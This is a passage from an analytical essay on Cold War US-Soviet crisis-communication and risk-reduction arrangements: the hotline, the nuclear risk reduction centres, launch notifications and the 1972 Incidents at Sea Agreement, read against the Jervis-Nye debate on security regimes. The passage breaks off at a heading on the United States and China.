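Nye and Jervis disagree partly because Jervis was judging the whole relationship by the standard of the Concert of Europe, while Nye was looking for rules within particular issues. Jervis's note about the degree of conflict allows for such rules, because the superpowers' interests clashed less over accidents than over missile numbers. Nye and Jervis still disagree about whether the rules had any effect of their own.

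The best test of whether the superpowers had a security regime would be whether a government kept a rule when it could have gained by cheating undetected, and whether it still kept the rule after the balance of power had shifted in its favour. Private records could also help if they showed officials arguing that the Soviet Union would reciprocate in later years, and not just that it would soon retaliate.

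The hotline is weak evidence of a security regime by this test, because neither side had anything to gain by cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat stronger evidence, since each superpower gave up the option of handing nuclear weapons to its allies. But both also had a selfish reason to keep those allies dependent.

The strongest evidence for Nye may come from Jervis's 1985 discussion of the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials privately examined complaints about the SALT agreements. Sometimes one side stopped or changed an activity that looked like a violation, and sometimes the complaining side accepted that the activity was allowed. A few critics thought the Soviet Union used the commission to help it deceive, but Jervis reports that most analysts credited the commission with settling several potentially disruptive disputes. Asking for an explanation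 before retaliating gives a rival some benefit of the doubt, but a government that stops an activity after its rival notices may simply be avoiding a response. Jervis also found no sign that the commission had helped the two sides better understand each other's wider interests, as the Concert's meetings may have done.

Jervis's standard is also hard to apply. The Concert's members were self-interested, and he says only that they took a broader and longer view than usual. A patient government may keep a rule for years out of self-interest because it expects to need the other side's cooperation later, so outsiders cannot easily tell where short-run self-interest ends. On the available evidence, Jervis seems right about the relationship as a whole. Nye makes a reasonable case for limited regimes, if the term includes rules that stabilized the two governments' expectations but seldom required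 them to give up something they badly wanted.

This makes Nye's view more useful for explaining how the agreements came about. Washington and Moscow could agree on a particular danger without trusting each other in general. This narrow scope also made the agreements less dependable, since good conduct on one issue gave little assurance about the next.

### Did experts change the superpowers' minds?

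Jervis later wrote in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that realists and their critics disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary, given that states want security. Governments might avoid unnecessary conflict by understanding their situation better. The political scientist Emanuel Adler thought that experts had brought this about with missile defence.

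In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler traces the ABM Treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists with shared beliefs and recognised expertise useful to policymakers. Its members included physicists who advised the White House and strategists from universities and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. Between about 1958 and 1960 they developed the theory of arms control that favoured protecting both sides' missiles but not their cities. Many senior American officers found this hard to accept, but the theory spread quickly. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control in 1960, and 20,000 copies of an enlarged edition soon sold out.

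According to Adler, the American government then adopted these ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas also reached Soviet experts. Scientists from both countries met at the Pugwash conferences, an international series on nuclear dangers. The Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann contributed a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the conference in India in early 1964. A smaller Soviet-American study group met for ten years, starting in 1965. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that put the central idea into practice.

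Soviet writers were discussing a possible change in military doctrine in 1964 and 1965, soon after the conference in India. The timing is consistent with the experts having had an influence, but it does not show that they persuaded anyone in Moscow. The Soviets had also just lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and fear may have influenced them as much as the theory did. One study that Adler cites dates the first signs of Soviet interest in Western ideas of arms control to the period after the crisis.

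Adler himself lists several other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign. They thought the Americans held a strong technological lead, and they wanted to lock in parity, improve relations with the West and free money for civilian use. A government could have all of these reasons without believing the theory. If it expected to lose a race in missile defence, it could support a ban purely out of concern about relative gains.

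The experts probably had more influence over what the two governments chose to limit than over whether they reached a deal. Without the theory, it is hard to see why American officials would have asked Moscow to leave its own cities exposed, or thought that this made the United States safer. A better test of Soviet belief would be a case where Soviet leaders thought they were ahead in missile defence and gave up their lead anyway.

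## The hotline and the risk reduction centres

On 26 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a letter outlining a settlement. American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode it. Two days later, Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. He used the radio because a broadcast would reach Kennedy sooner than a diplomatic message.

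Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a direct line to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested one to American officials. By the summer of 1962 both governments had proposed better communication between their leaders, but Soviet negotiators treated it as part of a plan for general disarmament, which had little chance of success. After the crisis, American negotiators argued that the two sides could adopt such measures one at a time. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, according to the history printed with the text in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963).

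### The line as built

The hotline was a pair of linked teleprinters, though people often imagine a red telephone. Schelling and Gorkin's idea had grown into a proposal for a telephone, but Simon and Simon explain that officials worried that in a live conversation a leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, or an interpreter might make a mistake. Text gave both leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated the message.

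The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as the backup. The two governments swapped four sets of teleprinters free of charge, so that each could print the other's alphabet, and the Americans sold Moscow the encoding machines at cost. Each government prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through the other side's embassy in its own capital, so neither had to reveal the codes it used for its own secrets. Each paid for the cable at its own end, and they split the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki.

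The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Operators at the two ends sent each other test messages every hour, and the Americans often used passages of literature. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* draws on the memories of Howard Patrick, a linguist who helped run the first machine. Both governments promised to keep the line working and to deliver any message promptly to their own leader, but they did not promise to reply.

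The United States and the Soviet Union made three agreements to modernise the hotline during the Cold War. In September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which were less exposed to damage than a long cable. The circuits came into service in 1978. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to Agreement on Measures to Improve the U.S.A.-USSR Direct Communications Link* shows that the two countries kept the original circuits running in the meantime. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could also send each other maps and drawings. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) dates the first working fax service to 1986. The Soviet Union again paid for the American equipment it received. The two governments updated the 1984 agreement in June 1988 by exchanging diplomatic notes.

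### Why relative gains hardly arose

Neither government gave up a weapon to get the hotline. The line let both communicate faster, and neither could get that benefit without the other getting it too, so even a government preoccupied with whether its rival gained more had little reason to refuse.

Some Americans still thought the hotline was a bad bargain. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party accused the Kennedy administration of seeking accommodation with communism without "adequate safeguards and compensating gains for freedom", and complained that it had opened a hotline with an enemy before opening one with a friend. It is unclear what compensation a teleprinter link required. The complaint about allies was more reasonable, because European governments could fear that the superpowers would settle matters without them. But that fear was about what third countries might lose, and it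 gave neither superpower a reason to think the other had got the better deal.

### The wars of 1967 and 1973

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* calls the message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, the first substantive one on the line, although eNCA reports that the Americans had already used it to tell Moscow of Kennedy's assassination. Kosygin asked President Lyndon Johnson to press Israel to stop fighting. The line still ended at the Pentagon, and according to *The Liberty Incident*, a private website, Robert McNamara had it extended to the White House when he learned this. The two governments exchanged 20 messages in six days.

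The line most clearly helped to prevent a misreading on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and explained that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet officers following the American fleet might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

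The line also helped somewhat with a false accusation. Soviet newspapers had claimed that American planes were fighting for Israel, and on 6 June Johnson objected, pointing out that Moscow knew where his aircraft carriers were. Soviet officials checked with their own ships and found no sign of American involvement, and the claim disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson the result, so American diplomats went on rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

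On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the line to warn that unless they stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson made no threat in return. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not mean to take Damascus, and he asked for help in reaching the Syrians because the United States no longer had an embassy there. The fighting stopped that day. Simon and Simon credit the level-headed American response for the peaceful outcome, but they also think Kosygin's gamble paid off by saving his allies from a worse defeat. A leader who was readier to threaten might therefore gain more from the line, even though both sides had it on equal terms.

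Simon and Simon also consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, because the rest of Soviet diplomacy could not keep up with it. The Soviet leaders settled their ceasefire terms on the night of 5 June, but Kosygin did not send them for about ten hours. Meanwhile, Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were short of instructions, and a deputy foreign minister rang New York on an open telephone line to say that new ones were coming. On 10 June a KGB officer was due to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had exchanged their messages by the time the two met. If that exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide on intervention without the officer's report.

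During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire and had trapped Egypt's Third Army. The National Security Archive, an American research organisation, has published these messages. But he sent the most alarming message of the crisis, a letter of 24 October, through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. In the letter, reproduced in part in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), he urged the two countries to act together and appealed to the understanding between them. He also warned that if the Americans would not join him, he might have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

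The letter arrived at about 10 p.m., and in response American officials raised the alert level of their forces, including nuclear forces, to Defcon III. Nixon's reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 the next morning, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. Nixon later quoted the threat back to Brezhnev over the hotline and told him Washington had taken it seriously.

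American officials had long seen Soviet conduct in this war as an attempt to undermine American influence. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises a *New York Times* article that finds bad crisis management a more likely explanation. If that is right, the two governments misjudged each other badly even though they had a hotline. Nixon was also reportedly indisposed when the letter came, so a direct line to him would have been of limited use.

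### Duties to notify

The 1963 agreement let each leader decide what to tell the other and when. The accident-measures agreement of 30 September 1971 added duties to notify the other side. It grew out of the SALT talks. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the Soviets asked for restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft and for common action against attacks by third parties. The Americans proposed notifications instead. Limits on where submarines and bombers could go would probably have constrained the United States more, since it relied on them more heavily. The negotiators left those limits out and so avoided a dispute over which side would gain more.

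The table sets out the main duties under this agreement and two later ones.

| What happens | Who gives notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon (1971) | Each side, to the other | Immediately |
| A missile-warning system picks up an unidentified object, or shows signs of interference (1971) | The side whose system it is | Immediately |
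| A missile launch that will go beyond national territory towards the other side (1971) | The side launching | In advance, with no minimum period |
| Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile (1988) | The side launching | At least 24 hours ahead |
| One major exercise with heavy bombers each year (1989) | The side holding it | At least 14 days ahead |

The two immediate duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so each government must judge this for itself. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could decide that no such risk existed. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. State Department, 1971) also requires the side whose weapon is involved to try at once to make it harmless, and both sides to send urgent messages mainly by the hotline.

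Routine notices, such as those for missile tests, needed a different kind of channel because they didn't require a president's attention. In 1983 a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how events that autumn made the idea more urgent. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles later that month, and in November some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack.

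President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to explore the idea of risk reduction centres, and their governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. The senators had wanted the centres to help manage crises and to discuss nuclear doctrine. The Soviet delegation insisted on a narrower role, and the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) limits the centres mainly to exchanging notices under other agreements. One centre is in the State Department in Washington and the other is in the defence ministry in Moscow. Each government staffs its own centre, both centres use the same make and model of terminal, and representatives meet at least once a year. On the American side, technical staff are on duty 24 hours a day, translate messages as they arrive and send them to the relevant agencies. They test the line every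 two hours by contacting the staff at the other end.

The centres were soon given launch notices to handle. In May 1988 the two governments were still negotiating START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, but their drafts on launch notices were already very similar. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the Americans therefore proposed signing that provision separately, and the two sides did so on 31 May, about two weeks later. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new notice.

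Launch notices come closer than the hotline to creating a problem of relative gains, because a rival that knows where a missile will land can send ships and aircraft to watch. Both superpowers tested missiles regularly and already monitored each other, so they probably gave away similar amounts of information. China has resisted a formal agreement of this kind with the United States, and Alberque and colleagues report that it cites concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering.

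Even the United States and Russia failed to carry out more ambitious plans. In 2000 they agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work with data from both countries' early-warning systems, but it never opened. The two governments disagreed over funding, liability and tax. Russia also refused to start a related system of launch notices while the United States and NATO pursued missile defence in Europe, which Russia thought would put it at a disadvantage.

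### The Norwegian rocket

In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. The Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, as usual, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the defence ministry or the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his senior commanders considered activating the briefcases used to order a nuclear launch.

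Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. This seems likely, since the centre was in the defence ministry and its staff handled such messages routinely. But Norway had no arrangement to use it, and even a message to the right ministry must reach the crew on duty before the launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that a government needs someone to pick up the message, a procedure for passing it on, and speed. Norway's notice was picked up but not passed on to the right people, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed for AI in 2026 could fail in the same way.

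They contrast the rocket with 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its military alert after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's end of the direct link between the two militaries was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, but the 1987 agreement allows either side to send messages beyond those required as a sign of good will, and the staff were already there to receive it.

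### Cyber incidents and the 2016 warning

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. If either government found an intrusion that appeared to come from the other's territory, it could now ask about it through a channel that officials on both sides already monitored.

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow against interfering in it. Armitage had been explaining an American action that Russia might have misunderstood, whereas the Obama administration was objecting to something it believed Russia had done on purpose. Russia denied interfering. The channel ensured that the warning arrived and marked it as serious, but the Americans could not use it to establish the facts or make Moscow stop. It is unclear whether the warning changed Russia's behaviour.

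### Lines that go unused, and messages that deceive

A government may have a hotline and not use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two countries had hotlines, but Alberque and colleagues note that India did not use them to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later, at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. An official who must explain a stray missile on a line reserved for emergencies has good reason to hesitate. Routine use is the best available remedy, because staff who exchange notices every week know whom to contact and need no special permission to do it.

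A government may also use a hotline to mislead. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message in 1967 was a diversion, meant to buy time for his Arab allies while he still thought they could win. They note that he had checked the machine before the war and that his message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. This evidence is circumstantial, since officials who expected a war might well prepare a message in advance without meaning to deceive anyone.

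Launch notices carry a more serious version of this risk, because a government could announce a test and launch a real attack. A notice states where the missile should come down, so the other side can protect itself by watching on radar for a missile heading somewhere else. A government that expects to send thousands more notices also has a reason to tell the truth in them, although this would hardly restrain one that was about to start a nuclear war. A country can therefore rely on notices safely only as an addition to its own warning systems.

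The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can show how much these links have reduced the danger. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented accidental escalation. The number of messages shows only that people are using the centres. The *Liberty* and Armitage messages are more persuasive because each explained an alarming movement of forces at the time, but the other side might have worked out the truth without them.

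### The links in 2026

The risk reduction centres still appear to be working. In 2023, after Russia suspended New START, their staff were exchanging test messages several times a day. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Since New START expired in February 2026, neither government has accused the other of failing to announce a launch. Alberque and colleagues infer from this that both are complying with the 1988 agreement. Their inference is reasonable, but most information about compliance is confidential, so the lack of accusations is only modest evidence of it.

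The status of the leaders' hotline is less certain. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the two presidents had a secure line but were not using it at the time. Neither government has announced that it is closing the line.

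## The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The hotline and the risk reduction centres helped officials explain a dangerous event or announce one in advance. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent collisions between ships and aircraft that were harassing each other on the high seas.

### Harassment and the American offer

For about fifteen years after the Second World War, most dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces took place in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes inside it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one account that more than 200 American airmen were lost on these flights. The Soviet navy was mainly a coastal force until the 1960s, when it began to operate around the world and the dangerous encounters moved to sea.

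Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, dazzled them with searchlights and got in the way of aircraft carriers that were launching planes or taking on supplies. Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, complained that American jets flew low over Soviet ships and that American ships blocked their path. The naval historian David Winkler collects these complaints in a paper in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). He also quotes Elmo Zumwalt, who later ran the US Navy, calling the encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". Zumwalt had taken part in one himself in 1962, against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic.

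The American public noticed the problem in May 1967, when the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. The United States protested, and the next day a different Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, proposed that the government consider letting the navy open fire when Soviet ships challenged it this way. On 16 April 1968, President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on safety at sea.

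Moscow ignored the offer for two and a half years, even though a Soviet bomber crashed that May while making close passes by the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone aboard the bomber (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Incidents became much rarer from late 1968 until the end of 1969, without any agreement. They increased again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships.

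On 10 November 1970 a Soviet official told the American embassy in Moscow that his government was ready to talk. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal*, and some of the destroyer's crew had died. An American diplomat wondered whether the collision had prompted the reply, but Winkler dismisses the idea in his paper, arguing that no bureaucracy moves that fast. The diplomat also suggested that Moscow wanted to make up for its treatment of an American general, whom it had held for almost three weeks after his plane strayed into Soviet Armenia.

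Soviet officers had more lasting reasons to want rules. During the first round of talks, a Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had grown quickly and had put men in their early thirties, who had trained on the weapons, in command of its new missile ships. He said his superiors doubted that all of them had the maturity or ship-handling skill for the job. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown, and the navy could not protect it everywhere from American harassment.

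Redden and Saunders think both governments acted mainly because they feared a collision could escalate, though they admit the evidence is too limited to rank the motives exactly. In the earlier air incidents, ground controllers had usually directed the pilots constantly. At sea, many ships might be close together, and a fight between two of them could draw in the rest before either government understood what had happened.

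### What the negotiators left out

The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then under secretary of the navy, led the American side. The delegations reached a provisional understanding that met the main American aims. Warner attributed this partly to the Soviet delegation's willingness to postpone questions about how the two sides' aircraft should behave near each other, according to *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), a set of White House memoranda. He expected Moscow to want some concession on aircraft before approving the rest.

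Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who worked for Henry Kissinger, thought a formal agreement was probably in the American interest, but he wanted a study first to make sure the next American position would "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". Kissinger (1971) ordered the study a week later in *National Security Study Memorandum 140* and asked in particular about American aircraft flying close to Soviet aircraft and ships.

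The hardest dispute was over whether to set a minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. Soviet negotiators wanted one, which would have been easier for an inexperienced captain to obey than an instruction to stay well clear. The US Navy refused, partly because it gathered intelligence by getting close. American intelligence officers argued that the Soviets would lose less from a fixed distance, because they could learn a good deal by visiting American warships, which opened to the public on hundreds of port calls abroad. Soviet ships were much less accessible. American officials also worried that a fixed distance would set a precedent in the law of the sea talks then under way.

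The Americans objected because they thought a fixed distance would make them lose more intelligence than the Soviets, even though it would have applied equally to both navies and made both safer. The Soviets eventually accepted general wording on the understanding that they could raise the subject again, which they did at later meetings. Some American participants have since told Winkler that the proposal was probably benign.

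The 1972 agreement also covers submarines only while they are on the surface, so it has no rules for encounters between submerged ones. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to American insistence. The most likely reason is that submarines depend on staying hidden, and a captain could hardly signal his intentions or complain about a near miss without revealing his submarine's location. The United States had also resisted restrictions on submarines in the 1971 talks on accident measures.

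The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, a few days before Nixon left for Moscow. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, had thought the summit guaranteed success, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov on 25 May.

### The rules

The agreement required captains to follow the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions. It also addressed situations that those rules barely covered, especially surveillance and encounters with aircraft.

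| Situation | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Ships close to each other | Stay well clear, so that there is no risk of collision |
| One ship watching another | Keep a distance that avoids collision, and do not embarrass or endanger the other ship |
| Ships sailing in formation | Do not hinder the formation's manoeuvres, and do not manoeuvre a formation through busy shipping lanes |
| Ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies | Keep out of the way |
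| Mock attacks | Do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges |
| Aircraft near ships or other aircraft | Approach with great caution, and do not stage mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them |
| Exercises with submerged submarines | Show the international signal that warns of them |
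| Activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft | Give notice, normally three to five days ahead |

In May 1973 the two governments added a protocol that banned mock attacks on each other's non-military ships. The ban gave the Soviet merchant fleet some of the protection Moscow may have wanted.

A captain also needs to know what the other ship is about to do. In 1974, the two navies agreed on a special set of signals that crews could send by flag, flashing light or radio. A short prefix showed that a signal came from the American-Soviet list and not the ordinary international code.

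If a captain thought the other side had broken a rule, the captain's navy complained to the other navy through the naval attaché in the capital. Under the U.S. Navy's 2008 instructions to its own forces, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements*, a ship first sends a short message so that officials can talk to the Russian attaché while the event is fresh. Within 15 working days, it sends a detailed report, including a chronology, a chart of both ships' movements and photographs or video. The instructions describe clear video as by far the most convincing evidence. They also require reports on alleged American violations and tell officers not to describe these exchanges as diplomatic protests.

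The two navies meet once a year to go through the year's complaints. Vice Admiral John "Blackie" Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in Washington in May 1973, told his delegation not to boast or show interest in secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the meeting began badly because an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. For reasons he never understood, Weinel told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev was delighted by what he took for honesty and repeated the story all week.

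### Did dangerous encounters become rarer?

Pedrozo gives the most specific figure, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes it from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The count depends heavily on that definition. Winkler's 2017 book lists about 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review of it, *Incidents at Sea*. At 100 a year, the navies would have reached that total in two and a half years, so the two figures must be counts of different things.

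Officials who dealt with the problem agreed that it had eased. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He was defending a programme his own department ran, but as an opponent of Soviet naval power he had little reason to flatter Moscow. The agreement's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because the navies had already had a quiet year in 1969 without an agreement, and relations were generally improving in 1972.

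The war of October 1973 was a better test because relations were getting worse. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and the United States raised its nuclear alert level. Pedrozo reports that the two fleets had no serious incidents and gives the agreement part of the credit. Captains may have been careful simply because a mistake would have been so dangerous. But they had been reckless in other tense periods, and this time they had rules to follow and had recently seen their admirals discuss complaints in Washington.

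### Reviews after détente

The agreement came under more strain after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and of two more later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May.

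A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against skipping the review because the Soviets might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that the two sides would have to negotiate it again. He added that the review was the place to complain about violations, so the Americans needed it more than usual. The delegation went but turned down the lavish social events outside Moscow. This hurt the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

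The reviews continued in the same frugal style under Reagan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York in 1979, and in 1981 it visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden centre in Virginia. The meetings still changed what crews did. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet objections, the US Navy had changed how its fighters joined up with Soviet bombers.

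In September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. This was a serious breach of the agreement, and Moscow had obvious reasons not to want the Americans to find anything. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and the Soviets did. At the 1984 review, the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly and tried hard to restore confidence.

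This episode is also useful evidence in the dispute between Jervis and Nye over security regimes. The Soviet navy gave up something its government probably wanted because it valued the agreement, or at least its relationship with the US Navy. But it did so only after the Americans complained, and where American crews could see it. The episode therefore does not show that Soviet captains would have kept a rule they could break unseen.

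Only one annual review in these years was postponed for long. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, in East Germany, the US defence secretary moved the review from May to November.

### The Black Sea collisions

The most famous collisions after 1972 happened in the Black Sea in February 1988. Two American warships entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The Americans were asserting the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's territorial sea if it doesn't threaten that country.

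Pedrozo counts this among the problems with the 1972 agreement. Strictly speaking, the agreement applies on the high seas, outside territorial waters. The captains on both sides also knew what they were doing, so better signals would not have helped. The two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, and the Soviet navy used the collision to assert that they did not.

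They settled the matter in 1989 by publishing a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, which confirmed that warships have this right. According to an article by Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute, this did not settle the old argument about fixed distances. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was again complaining that the 1972 agreement did not specify any.

The two militaries had meanwhile begun to apply the naval model elsewhere. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for dangerous encounters on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, using the Incidents at Sea text as its guide. It produced the agreement on dangerous military activities, which Crowe and the chief of the Soviet General Staff signed on 12 June 1989. Other governments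 copied the Incidents at Sea Agreement more directly. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

### Why the two navies kept it

Participants say the agreement worked largely because naval officers ran it themselves. A review on the news site Khabarhub reports that Winkler considers the attaché channel and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability. The officers on both sides had commanded ships and could tell a bad manoeuvre from a hostile one. The Soviet navy had another reason to protect the agreement, because it ranked low among the Soviet armed services and was the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought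 this explained why the Soviet navy was so conciliatory in 1984.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article, and keeping the reviews private probably helped it succeed. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes a rubber stamp that the US Navy used to mark review papers for American and Soviet eyes only. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and say that the pilot would be punished. The admiral would have found this much harder to say in front of reporters.

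The narrow scope made agreement easier too, because the delegations did not have to decide who should control the Mediterranean or whether the Soviet navy was too large. They could also build on maritime rules that both countries' sailors already knew. The broad declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed the same month did not build on any such rules.

All of this mattered mainly because the two sides were about equally exposed. Early in the Cold War the Americans did most of the spying at sea and from the air, since they had bases all around the Soviet Union. By 1970 Soviet ships and aircraft were regularly collecting intelligence off both American coasts and following American fleets, and each side could harass the other just as easily. Redden and Saunders argue that this gave both sides a reason to want rules that made surveillance safer without stopping it. This balance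 also explains why each could accept the rules without fearing that the other would gain much more.

The agreement did benefit the Soviet Union more in one respect. By treating the Soviet navy as a partner, the Americans gave it the standing of an equal, although the naval balance still heavily favoured the West. The US Navy apparently thought this a minor concession in return for fewer collisions.

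### Did competition only change its form?

The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang is more critical of the agreement. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he argued from American records that both governments cared less about solving a shared problem than about reducing incidents in a way that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement did not ease tension but "merely changed the form of confrontation".

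The records support the first part of this claim. The White House memoranda of November 1971 are largely about protecting American operations and intelligence, and the US Navy rejected the clearest possible safety rule because it expected the rule to put it at a disadvantage. The Soviet navy wanted prestige and protection for merchant ships. But these motives don't count against the agreement, because two governments with purely selfish aims still found terms that both preferred to the collisions. They did so partly by leaving out subjects on which one of them expected to lose.

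Zhang is also right that the competition went on. The two navies kept following each other, and American captains went to the Barents Sea and the Black Sea knowing they would annoy the Soviets. But the agreement was mainly meant to prevent collisions, so it largely served its purpose if the new form of confrontation involved fewer of them. A stronger version of his criticism would be that safer encounters encouraged both navies to seek more of them, which might have raised the total risk even as each encounter became less dangerous. The available counts are too crude to test this, but the possibility is a reason for caution when officials present a fall in incidents as a fall in danger.

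### The United States and China

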